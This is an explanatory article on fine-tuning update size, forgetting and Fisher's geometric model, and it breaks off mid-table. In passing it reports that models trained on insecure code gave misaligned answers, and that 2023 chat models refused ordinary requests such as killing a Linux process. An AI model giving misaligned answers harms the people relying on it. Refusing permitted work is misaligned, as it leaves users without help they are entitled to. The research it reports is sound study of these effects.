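# Do Large Fine-Tuning Updates Disrupt More Unrelated Behaviors Than Small Ones?

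## What is a fine-tuning update, and what does it mean for one to be large?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already been trained on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It uses a much smaller set of data to teach the model something specific, such as answering questions, writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes the same numbers that pretraining set, so it can also alter behavior that nobody meant to change. A natural guess is that bigger changes alter more of this behavior, usually for the worse. Fisher's geometric model, well known in evolutionary biology, is a similar argument about random changes to organisms with many traits. Testing the guess on language models takes care, mainly because researchers use "big" to mean at least five different things.

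### Weights, steps and updates

A language model takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training also uses a measure of error called the loss. For text, this is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A single token's loss is about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability was 0.1.

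Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, a computer takes a batch of examples and calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Most language-model training uses an optimizer named Adam, which divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so steep and shallow slopes produce similar movements. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, puts the movement at about one learning rate per weight per step.

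Fine-tuning generally uses lower learning rates than pretraining. For example, the open model OLMo 2 had a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in supervised fine-tuning (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In supervised fine-tuning, people collect prompts with good answers, and the model trains on those answers with the same loss as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several answers of its own, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well and lowers the probability of the rest.

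Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the old weights as Φ₀ and the new ones as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the update, the sum of the changes made at each training step. For example, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They made one pass through the data in batches of eight, which took 750 steps. For full fine-tuning, in which every weight may change, they used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

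### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning of a large model needs a lot of memory, because Adam keeps running estimates for every weight it trains. The method that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. It leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. The LoRA rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. The scaling factor, α, is constant. B starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's behavior at the start of training.

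*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses the example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8. The full matrix has 16,777,216 entries. B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768, so there are 65,536 numbers to train, or one for every 256 in the full matrix.

Rank limits the directions an update can take but not its length, so the LoRA update is not necessarily 256 times smaller. At rank 1, ΔW is a single column b times a single row a, and its length is the length of b times the length of a. Making b a thousand times longer makes ΔW a thousand times longer too, still at rank 1. A full-rank update can also be small. Adding 0.001 to each entry on the diagonal of the matrix gives an update of the highest possible rank, 4,096, with a length of only 0.064. If the original entries are around 0.02 in size, the whole matrix has a length of about 82, so this update moves it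 by less than a thousandth of its length.

LoRA's scaling factor, α/r, also complicates comparisons. Hu and colleagues note that tuning α is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. It also found that dividing by r makes the start of the learning curve practically identical at every rank. A LoRA run and a full fine-tuning run at the same learning rate therefore don't take comparable steps.

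### Settings and outcomes

A researcher chooses the learning rate, number of steps and rank before training starts, but has to measure the resulting update norm and behavioral shift afterwards.

The update norm is the length of the update, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight. Researchers often divide it by the norm of the original weights, so a value of 0.01 means the update's norm is 1% of the original weights' norm. Li, Lu and Liu (2026) do this in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) reports this ratio separately from the update's rank, which counts how many directions take part in the update.

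Training settings such as the learning rate and number of steps influence the norm but don't determine it. Suppose that in the 750-step run above, the learning rate stayed constant and Adam moved a weight by 0.00002 in the same direction at every step. The weight would move 750 × 0.00002 = 0.015 in total. If the direction of each step were random, the weight would typically end up about 0.0005 from where it started, roughly 27 times less, because that distance grows with the square root of the number of steps.

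*PRISM* (2026) tracked two models through 960 steps of reinforcement learning and found that most of the weight movement came in the first 200 to 400 steps, after which the total distance moved leveled off. The number format can affect the size of an update as much as the schedule does. Many setups store weights in a 16-bit format that is too coarse to register a very small change. Shiromani found that at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, rounding erased the steps for 99% of the weights in a half-billion-parameter model. With a 32-bit copy of the weights and an otherwise identical recipe, the model moved between 1.5 and 14 times as far at the two lower learning rates tested.

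### Behavioral shift

What users meet is the model's output, and a change in weights matters to them only as far as the output changes. The usual measure of behavioral shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the old and new output probabilities. In its forward form, with π₀ for the original model and π for the fine-tuned one, it is

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) ln[π₀(y)/π(y)]

with the sum running over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and fine-tuning moves their probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4. The first answer contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6), about 0.365, and the second contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), about −0.139. The total is about 0.23 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

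The order of the two models matters. Swapping them gives the reverse KL divergence, which is about 0.31 for the same example. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and Lambert explains that this penalty normally uses reverse KL. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses forward KL to study forgetting.

The average KL divergence over real text tends to be lower than in the two-answer example, because most tokens in an answer are easy to predict and their probabilities hardly change. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports a reverse KL divergence of 0.071 per token for a 7-billion-parameter model after 500 steps of reinforcement learning on one medical task. The value also depends on the prompts used to measure it. A model could change a great deal on medical questions and not at all on poetry, so a KL value is hard to interpret without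 a description of the test text.

Updates with the same norm can change a model's behavior by very different amounts, so the norm alone isn't enough to predict the behavioral shift. Shiromani measured publicly released models and found that supervised fine-tuning had moved the weights by about 15% of their norm, and reinforcement learning by about 0.1%. He then compared each update with random weight changes of equal norm from the same starting point. Measured by KL divergence, the supervised updates shifted the output about 5 times as much as the random changes did, and the reinforcement-learning updates roughly 400 to 1,500 times as much. The supervised updates may still have the larger total effect, because for small changes KL divergence grows with the square of the distance. Researchers disagree about which measure of size best predicts forgetting.

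### Different is not the same as worse

The target behavior is what the fine-tuning data is meant to teach. Any other change in behavior is an off-target change, and KL divergence does not measure whether it is good or bad. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, an everyday computing task, apparently because of the word "kill". If fine-tuning lowered the probability of that refusal from 0.9 to 0.6, most people would call it an improvement. They would call the same drop in the probability of the right answer to a history question damage, though the KL divergence is 0.23 nats in both cases.

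Judging off-target change therefore requires tests of particular behaviors. The most common are benchmarks of abilities that the fine-tuning did not target, and a drop in these scores is called forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues used six, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. Some researchers instead measure the loss on general text such as encyclopedia articles. This takes less compute and detects small changes, but it is harder to tell how a given rise in loss affects users.

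Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses ten correct answers out of a hundred and gains ten others has the same average as before. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count flips from right to wrong separately from flips from wrong to right. They also correct for guessing, since a model that guesses at random on two-choice questions will flip from right to wrong on a quarter of them with no change in what it knows. Even a flip that isn't due to guessing may not mean the model has lost knowledge. They found that models specialized for code could answer a question about US presidents and then go on to write program code, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to extract.

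Safety work also relies on refusal tests and free-form questions. Refusal tests count how many harmful requests a model turns down. They also need harmless requests that merely sound bad, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Free-form questions cover a wider range of behavior. After training models on insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt asked them eight open questions, none about code, and collected 800 answers from each model in the standard test. A second language model scored every answer, and the misalignment rate was the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned. They also trained control models on secure code to separate the effect of the security flaws from the effect of training on code at all.

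### Matched and unmatched comparisons

Suppose two runs use the same data, and the model with the larger update forgets more. The size of the update may be the cause. But the larger update probably came from more steps or a higher learning rate, and that model has probably also learned more of the target behavior. The extra learning could have caused the extra forgetting, in which case a smaller update that taught the model as much would have made it forget as much. An unmatched comparison can't distinguish these explanations, but a matched one can at least rule out the second, because it compares models that have learned the target behavior equally well.

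*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) is a clear example of an unmatched comparison. It trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, on several tasks in a row. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 percentage points on earlier tasks, while LoRA lost 0.6, but full fine-tuning finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%. Full fine-tuning must therefore have learned the tasks much better to begin with, so LoRA had less accuracy to lose.

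*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) came close to an exact match when it taught new knowledge to a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Method | Questions learned | Questions forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Full fine-tuning | 168 | 188 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | LoRA, rank 16 | 168 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | Full fine-tuning | 191 | 264 |
| MedQA (medicine) | LoRA, rank 16 | 193 | 286 |

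Here the large gap is gone, and LoRA forgot slightly more on the medical test. This result comes from one small model at one rank, so it doesn't establish how LoRA behaves in general, but it shows how much of an apparent difference can depend on matching.

Models trained with different methods rarely reach exactly the same target performance, so researchers usually train many versions with different settings, plot target performance against retained abilities, and compare the best trade-offs each method reached. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models to do this. The choice of which settings to include can reverse a conclusion. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. When they ran each method only at its best learning rate for the new task, they reproduced the common finding that LoRA forgets less. When they included other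 learning rates, they could find, for any LoRA checkpoint, a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

Shrinking an update directly has the same problem. Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty on distance from the starting weights, and as they raised the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. Fewer side effects in such a run would prove little, because the model no longer learns the target behavior. Matching models on target performance is also imperfect, since two models that both score 100% on the target test may differ greatly in how firmly they learned the behavior, which the test cannot measure.

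Many papers do not clearly meet more basic requirements for a fair comparison. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that propose LoRA-like methods and found that only 25 clearly established comparable conditions, such as equal data and equal numbers of trainable weights. Only seven documented choosing from at least three learning rates for each method using separate validation data.

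## Why does Fisher's geometric model say that large changes are usually harmful?

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher gave a precise form to the idea that large random changes do more harm than small ones. He wanted to show that organisms adapt through many mutations of very small effect. His description took up no more than a page. Tenaillon recounts in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (2014) that biologists often cited it but seldom used it until the 1990s.

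Fisher compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. Shifting all its lenses at random by a large amount will almost certainly make the image worse. Tiny random shifts have a nearly even chance of sharpening it, because a small movement is about as likely to go the right way as the wrong way. Adding more lenses makes a large random shift even less likely to help, since all of them have to end up in roughly the right place.

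### From geometry to a probability

The model treats an organism as a point in a space with n axes, one for each trait, such as body size or beak length. One point in this space is the optimum, the best possible combination of traits. The organism's fitness, roughly how well it survives and reproduces, depends only on its distance z from the optimum. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

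Let c be the part of the step that points toward the optimum, with a negative value if the step points away. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new squared distance is

(z − c)² + (r² − c²) = z² − 2zc + r²

The first bracket covers movement along the line to the optimum, and the second covers sideways movement. The mutation helps only if 2zc is greater than r², or equivalently, if c is greater than r²/(2z). Doubling the step length in the same direction doubles the progress term, 2zc, but quadruples the r² term that offsets it.

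Because the direction is random, c averages zero. The squares of the step's n components add up to r², and no direction is special, so each component has an average square of r²/n. The typical size of c is therefore r/√n, which is much smaller than r when there are many traits. With more than about ten traits, c follows something close to a normal distribution (a bell curve), and the chance that a mutation helps is

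P ≈ 1 − Φ(x), where x = r√n/2z

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For an organism with 100 traits at a distance of 1 from the optimum, x is simply 5r:

| Step length r | x | Chance that the step helps | Average rise in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16% | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2% | 0.16 |

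The last column is r². Since c averages zero, 2zc drops out of the average, and a random step raises the squared distance by r² on average, whatever the number of traits and however poorly adapted the organism is. The number of traits affects how widely outcomes vary around that average. At r = 0.4, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.08 around the average rise of 0.16, so a mutation has to be two standard deviations better than average to leave the distance unchanged. With only two traits, a step of the same length would help about 44% of the time.

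No step longer than 2z, twice the distance to the optimum, can help. A step of exactly 2z straight toward the optimum lands just as far away on the other side, and a step of that length in any other direction lands farther away.

"Large" means large compared with the distance to the optimum. A step of 0.4 helps only 2% of the time at a distance of 1, but 42% of the time at a distance of 10. *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) gives the rule of thumb that a step has to be shorter than about z/√n to have an appreciable chance of helping, where z is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of traits. That is a tenth of the distance for 100 traits and a hundredth for 10,000.

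Hwang and colleagues also distinguish two versions of the model. In Fisher's original, a mutation has the same total length however many traits the organism has. In the other version, which they consider better supported, the typical change in each trait stays the same, so the total length grows with √n. Suppose an organism goes from 100 traits to 400, and the mutation's total length is 0.1 at first. If the length stays at 0.1, the chance of improvement falls from 31% to 16%, and the average rise in squared distance stays at 0.01. If the effect on each trait stays the same, the length doubles to 0.2, the chance falls to 2%, and the average rise quadruples.

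### Which helpful mutations last

Fisher concluded that evolution works mainly through tiny mutations. Gutenkunst and Sethna note in *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) that this conclusion was influential until the geneticist Motoo Kimura showed that it ignored the chance loss of helpful mutations. A new mutation starts in a single individual, which may die or fail to reproduce for unrelated reasons. In a large population, a helpful mutation's chance of spreading to everyone is only about twice its fitness advantage. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98% of the time, and one with a much smaller advantage almost always does.

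In the 100-trait organism, mutations of intermediate length are the most likely to spread. Tenaillon uses a formula in which fitness falls with distance z from the optimum as e^(−z²/2). With that formula, about 4,800 of every 10,000 mutations of length 0.01 help, but only 7 spread. At length 0.1, about 3,100 help and 40 spread. At length 0.4, about 230 help and 7 spread. The chance of spreading is highest at a length of around 0.12.

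Kimura's correction is about which mutations natural selection keeps. It doesn't change the probability that a single random step is harmful, which in Fisher's model is 69% at length 0.1 and 98% at length 0.4.

H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary geneticist, extended the analysis from one mutation to a whole sequence of them. Each successful mutation brings the organism closer to the optimum, which makes the next successful one smaller on average. When helpful mutations are rare and the number of traits, n, is large, Tenaillon gives the average gain as 4/n of the remaining shortfall in log fitness. With 100 traits, each successful mutation closes about 4% of the remaining gap, so halving the gap takes about 17 of them. Mutation sizes over the whole sequence follow a roughly exponential distribution, with many small mutations and a few large ones. Orr reviewed experiments showing a similar pattern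 in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999).

Even successful mutations have side effects. Blanquart, Achaz and colleagues (2014), in *Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model*, worked out the direction of successful mutations for an organism far from its optimum. The more traits the organism has, the less directly these mutations point toward the optimum. By the paper's formulas, a typical successful mutation in an organism with 100 traits has only about an eighth of its length in the useful direction. The rest is small changes to many other traits, which selection tolerates because the benefit outweighs them.

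### The cost of complexity

Orr also found that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly in Fisher's model, which he called a "cost of complexity". With more traits, fewer mutations help, and the helpful ones bring smaller gains. A mutation with a smaller gain is more likely to disappear by chance, and it contributes less to adaptation if it spreads. *The adaptive space of complexity* quotes his conclusion that the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of traits.

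That result rests on universal pleiotropy, the assumption that every mutation affects every trait. (Pleiotropy is the biologists' word for one mutation affecting several traits.) Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, reviewed surveys of six kinds of organism and found that most genes and mutations have detectable effects on only a few of the traits measured:

| Survey | Traits examined | Median number affected |
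|---|---|---|
| Yeast genes, cell shape | 279 | 7 |
| Nematode genes, early embryo | 44 | 4 |
| Mouse genes, body form and function | 308 | 6 |
| Human genes, diseases and other traits | 558 | 5 |

Some genes affect far more traits than the median, and the two most pleiotropic human genes in the survey each affected 123. The medians may also be too low, because a study can miss small effects. Zhang objects to universal pleiotropy partly because nobody could disprove it, since its defenders can always say that the missing effects were too small to detect.

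Changing fewer traits does not by itself make a mutation safer. Suppose an organism is off by 0.1 on each of 100 traits, for a total distance of 1 from the ideal. A mutation that moves every trait by about 0.04 has a length of 0.4 and helps 2% of the time. A mutation that moves only four traits by about 0.04 each is safer because its length is only 0.08, and it helps roughly a third of the time. If it moved those four traits by 0.2 each, its length would be 0.4 again and it could never help, because at best each trait would end up equally far from its ideal value on the other side.

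For the same reason, how much complexity slows adaptation depends on how a mutation's length grows with the number of traits it affects. Zhang writes the length as proportional to nᵇ, where n now counts only the affected traits. Orr assumed b = 0, so a mutation has the same length however many traits it affects. If each affected trait moves by a typical amount, b is 0.5, and adaptation slows down much less as n rises, because longer mutations bring larger gains when they help. Measured values of b are higher, about 0.60 for the shape of yeast cells and 0.72 for a set of traits in the plant *Arabidopsis*. At these values, complexity slows adaptation much less than Orr calculated, and some pleiotropy may speed it up, because the theory predicts the fastest adaptation when mutations affect an intermediate number of traits.

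Pleiotropy can also be modular, with each mutation confined to one group of related traits. Zhang reports that in the yeast, nematode and mouse data, the links between genes and traits cluster into such groups far more than they would by chance. In *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms*, Kim, Ardell and Kryazhimskiy (2026) compared modular and non-modular pleiotropy in a version of Fisher's model with two traits. When mutations affected both traits, the trait under stronger selection approached its optimum exponentially faster than the other. When each mutation affected only one trait, the two traits eventually improved at the same rate. The modular version also predicts two distinct phases in genome evolution, and the researchers found signs of these in data from a long-running *E. coli* experiment.

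Restricted pleiotropy can evolve. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* (Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon, 2011) simulated populations of neural networks with 4 to 19 nodes. Each mutation randomly changed one weight, and networks reproduced according to how closely their output matched a target curve. When the curve was more complicated, networks evolved so that each mutation affected a smaller part of the output. This let them match the curve more finely, but they also had a higher genetic load (a lasting loss of fitness from harmful mutations) because selection had more independent traits to maintain.

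### When the optimum moves

More complex organisms adapt in smaller steps when the optimum is fixed. But Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, found that these organisms adapt in larger steps when the optimum moves steadily, as it might when a climate warms.

One possible reason, based on Fisher's formula, is that more traits make helpful mutations rarer, so a population waits longer for one and falls further behind the optimum. As this distance, z, grows, steps that would once have overshot become useful. Matuszewski and colleagues also assumed that a mutation's effect on each trait stays the same when the organism has more traits, which makes its total effect larger to begin with. Their result shows that the best step size depends on both the distance to the optimum and the number of traits, but it doesn't mean that large random steps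 are safe.

### How well the model fits living things

Several experiments support the predictions about distance and size. Tenaillon describes work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations were helpful in very unfit strains, while researchers detected no helpful mutations in very fit ones. Burch and Chao gave a bacteriophage a harmful mutation and let small populations of it recover. The populations recovered through many mutations of small effect, which suggests that small helpful mutations are more common than large ones.

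A comparison across species points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used genetic variation in 11 animal species and subspecies to estimate how harmful new protein-changing mutations are. They classed 22% to 47% of these mutations as strongly harmful (lowering fitness by at least 1%) in mammals, against 0% to 5.4% in insects and birds. Fisher's model predicts this difference if mammals have more traits under selection and the effect on each trait doesn't shrink as the number of traits grows. Nobody can count those traits directly, so Lin and colleagues used stand-ins such as body mass and genome size, for which they found only some support. They also found a link between population size and how harmful mutations are, and mammals tend to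 have smaller populations.

The most demanding test is in *Epistasis and the structure of fitness landscapes* (Blanquart and Bataillon, 2015), which uses 26 published fitness landscapes from nine biological systems, including viruses, bacteria, fungi and fruit flies. Each landscape is a set of fitness measurements for organisms carrying different combinations of a few mutations. For each one, Blanquart and Bataillon simulated a million landscapes from a family of models that includes Fisher's and kept the simulations closest to the data. They then checked whether the real landscape differed from those simulations more than a landscape generated by the model would.

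The model fit broad statistics well, such as the average effect of a mutation and the average interaction between two mutations. But when Blanquart and Bataillon tested it against every individual fitness value, the model was plausible for only three of the nine systems: a mold, a bacteriophage adapting to its host, and bacteria adapting to methanol. The failures often involved pairs of mutations that interacted much more strongly than the model allows. Blanquart and Bataillon also had to leave out three combinations of mutations that killed the organism, because the model can't easily account for lethal mutations.

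These failures mostly concern how mutations combine, so they don't directly contradict the claim that longer random steps are more often harmful. The landscapes also contained almost no information about n, which is a bigger problem for numerical predictions because the formula requires n to calculate how short a step has to be. The biological evidence therefore supports the direction of Fisher's prediction much better than it supports any particular value from the table of step lengths.

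### What the prediction assumes

The formula assumes that mutations point in random directions, that fitness is equally sensitive in every direction, that every mutation affects every trait, and that there is a single optimum. The surveys of pleiotropy are evidence against the third assumption, at least in living things.

The assumption that changes have random directions matters most, and gradient descent departs from it by choosing its direction from the data. At a distance of 1 from the optimum, a step of 0.4 aimed straight at it reduces the distance to 0.6. A much less accurate step can still help. A step of length r taken at distance z from the optimum breaks even when the fraction of its length that points toward the optimum is r/2z. Here that fraction is one-fifth, which corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees from the right direction. With 100 traits, only about 2% of random steps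 of this length are at least that well aimed, and the other 98% do harm.

Equal sensitivity means that a step of a given length away from the optimum reduces fitness by the same amount whichever trait it changes. Gutenkunst and Sethna tested their own version of the model, in which each mutation changes a single biochemical constant, on landscapes where sensitivity varied by a factor of a trillion between the steepest and flattest directions. Their main result, about the spacing of the best available mutations, barely changed, because each constant affected a random mixture of steep and flat directions. But if one step lay entirely along a steep direction and another of equal length lay entirely along a flat one, they could differ in harm by a factor of up to a trillion, and length alone would be a poor predictor of the damage.

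The limit of 2z applies only when there is one optimum. If a second, equally good combination of traits exists far away, a step much longer than 2z could land close to it, though a random step in many dimensions would hardly ever do so. Even with a single optimum, an organism can get stuck before reaching it. Hwang and colleagues showed that when only a fixed set of mutations is available, many combinations of them can be local peaks, where adding or removing any one mutation lowers fitness even though a better combination exists.

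## Does the model's argument carry over to trained networks?

The argument carries over in part. In Fisher's model, a random step of length r raises the squared distance from the optimum by r² on average, and the disruption to behavior that fine-tuning does not target similarly grows with the square of the update's length. But a network is far more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, so it is hard to judge how much an update disrupts from its length without also knowing its direction. Gradient descent also does not step at random, at least with respect to the target behavior.

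### Aimed steps

In Fisher's model, a step straight toward the optimum helps as long as it is shorter than twice the distance to the optimum (2z), regardless of the number of traits, n. The factor √n in his formula reflects how rare well-aimed steps are among random ones, so it doesn't apply to a step that is known to be well aimed.

A random direction in a space of 100 dimensions has about one chance in 10³¹ of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient, according to a formula in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023).

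Selection gives evolution its direction, and this links it formally to gradient descent. Kucharavy and colleagues studied a simple search that tries many random weight changes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. They proved that as the number of tries grows without limit and the steps become very small, the winning change converges on average to the gradient descent step. Biologists have a similar result for whole populations, the multivariate breeder's equation, in which average traits move each generation along the gradient of log fitness, multiplied by a matrix of genetic variances. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, points out that this change in traits, unlike a single random mutation, always leads uphill, so a small enough change always improves fitness.

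With a realistic number of tries, selection steers the search only weakly. Kucharavy and colleagues tested their search on a network with 9,854 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, using 20 tries per step. If the loss is close to linear over such a short distance, the best of 20 random steps typically points about 89 degrees away from the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A gradient step could make the same progress with about 1/53 of the length. If side effects depended only on squared length, the search step's side effects would be about 2,800 times as large as the gradient step's.

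The search still reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. Kucharavy and colleagues attribute this to the many different directions that lower the loss. Even true gradients varied widely in their network, and were most often about 80 degrees apart when calculated from different batches of four images.

Researchers have also fine-tuned language models this way. An evolution strategy makes several copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and moves the model toward the copies that earned the most reward. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compares this with GRPO, a widely used gradient-based reinforcement learning method. The evolution strategy came close to GRPO on math and reasoning tasks, but it significantly degraded the model. Since the two methods performed similarly on the target tasks, a difference in how much they learned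 can't easily explain the damage. A more likely cause is that most of each evolutionary step is random, even with respect to the reward.

### One target among many behaviors

A gradient step is computed only from the target loss. Each off-target behavior has its own optimum in weight space, and a well-trained model may already be close to it. The distance to the optimum, z in Fisher's model, is then near zero, so almost no step can improve that behavior.

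Kucharavy and colleagues found that about half of all random changes improved their digit network when its weights had random starting values. At the end of training, every random change they tried made it worse. This supports the part of Fisher's argument that concerns distance from the optimum, although results from a network this small are weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

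A fine-tuning step is aimed at improving the target behavior, and its effect on another behavior depends on how the gradients of the two behaviors line up. If the same direction improves both, the other behavior gets better too, as might happen when training on algebra also helps with geometry. If the directions conflict, the other behavior gets worse. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the step is barely aimed at improving or worsening a truly unrelated behavior.

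Training also corrects errors on the target repeatedly. It recalculates the gradient after each step, so if one step goes slightly too far, the next can go back, and a large update can build up without any single step overshooting by much. Training doesn't correct the off-target losses this way unless its data includes examples of those behaviors. Fisher's warning about large changes therefore applies to each step for the target, but to the whole update for everything else.

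### Uneven curvature

A standard approximation gives the off-target cost of an update. Let δ be the update, written as a list of weight changes. If δ is small enough, the off-target loss changes by about

gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the off-target loss at the original weights. The first term is the sum of the slope for each weight times the change in that weight. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slopes change as the weights move. For movement in a single direction, the second term is half the curvature in that direction times the squared distance.

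Fisher's model is the special case in which the loss is half the squared distance to the optimum, so the curvature is 1 in every direction. From a point at distance z from the optimum, a step of length r with a component c toward it changes the loss by −zc + r²/2. This is half the change in squared distance that Fisher's geometry gives.

The first term can raise or lower the off-target loss. At a minimum of that loss, g is zero, so only the second term remains, and it can't be negative there. KL divergence from the original model always starts at a minimum, because it is zero before any update and can't go lower. For small updates, the divergence is therefore about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix.

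*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) uses this expression to predict how much an update degrades a model's alignment, meaning its safety-critical behavior. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the predictions accounted for about 99% of the variation in measured degradation (R² = 0.991). Calculating the prediction requires the whole matrix F as well as the update. The expression predicts the damage from a particular update, but it doesn't explain why harmless training data would push the weights in a sensitive direction.

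An update's direction can have a very large effect on the off-target loss. If g is zero and the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. A step of 5 in the flat direction raises it by ½ × 0.01 × 5² = 0.125, which is a quarter as much, even though the step is 50 times as long.

Now suppose there are 1,000 directions, 10 with a curvature of 100 and 990 with a curvature of 0.01. An update of length 1 has these costs:

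| Where the update points | Rise in off-target loss |
|---|---|
| Entirely in steep directions | 50 |
| At random | About 0.5 on average |
| Entirely in flat directions | 0.005 |

On average, only 1% of the random update's squared length is in the steep directions, but that 1% causes about 99% of the damage. Doubling the length of any of these updates quadruples the damage it does, as in Fisher's model. But an update in the steep directions would still do 100 times as much damage as an update ten times as long in the flat directions.

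Real networks seem to have this kind of unevenness. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, cite earlier studies of trained networks in which most curvatures were close to zero and a few were very large. They argue that language-model fine-tuning has the same structure, with a small number of steep directions that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of weights. They infer this from how training behaves, without measuring the full range of curvatures. For example, on three benchmarks and in models with half a billion to 7 billion parameters, the gain from picking the best random weight change leveled off after 30 to 40 tries.

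If they are right, the n in Fisher's formula should be much smaller than the number of weights. For example, if a model has a billion weights and is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, but only 100 directions affect the loss, a random step of length 316 moves it a distance of only about 0.1 within those directions. The step has a 31% chance of helping, the same as a step of 0.1 for Fisher's organism with 100 traits. If all billion directions mattered equally, a step of 316 could never help, because it is far longer than twice the distance to the optimum.

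This estimate is for one loss at a time. Liang and colleagues studied the reward on particular tasks, but a model has thousands of other behaviors, and each may have its own steep directions. A direction that is flat for arithmetic could be steep for refusing dangerous requests. The number of directions that matter for at least one behavior could therefore be much larger than 100, but we can't tell how large from the evidence on task rewards.

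Flat directions can also reduce performance when there are many of them. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems. With the settings held constant, the reward on the training problems rose, peaked and then fell, both with an evolution strategy and with GRPO. They reproduced this in a simple mathematical model with 128 directions, of which 16 had a curvature of 1 and 112 had a curvature of 0.05. The 16 steep directions settled quickly, producing the early gains. Random noise kept moving the weights in the 112 flat directions, where the pull back to the optimum was 20 times weaker, and the effect of the accumulated drift eventually exceeded the gains. Reducing the noise made the decline smaller.

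Real fine-tuning updates are also not random samples of steep and flat directions. Shiromani's comparison showed that they shift the output much more than random changes of equal norm. This is expected because a weight has a large slope when the target outputs are sensitive to it. If the same directions also control other outputs, treating an update as random with respect to off-target behavior may underestimate its effect.

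### Learning rates and overshooting

Curvature also determines how large a single step can be before it makes the target loss worse. Ridenhour works through the simplest case, a single trait x whose best value is zero. With a learning rate of η and a curvature of a, one gradient step takes x to (1 − ηa)x. Starting from x = 1:

| ηa | New position | Result |
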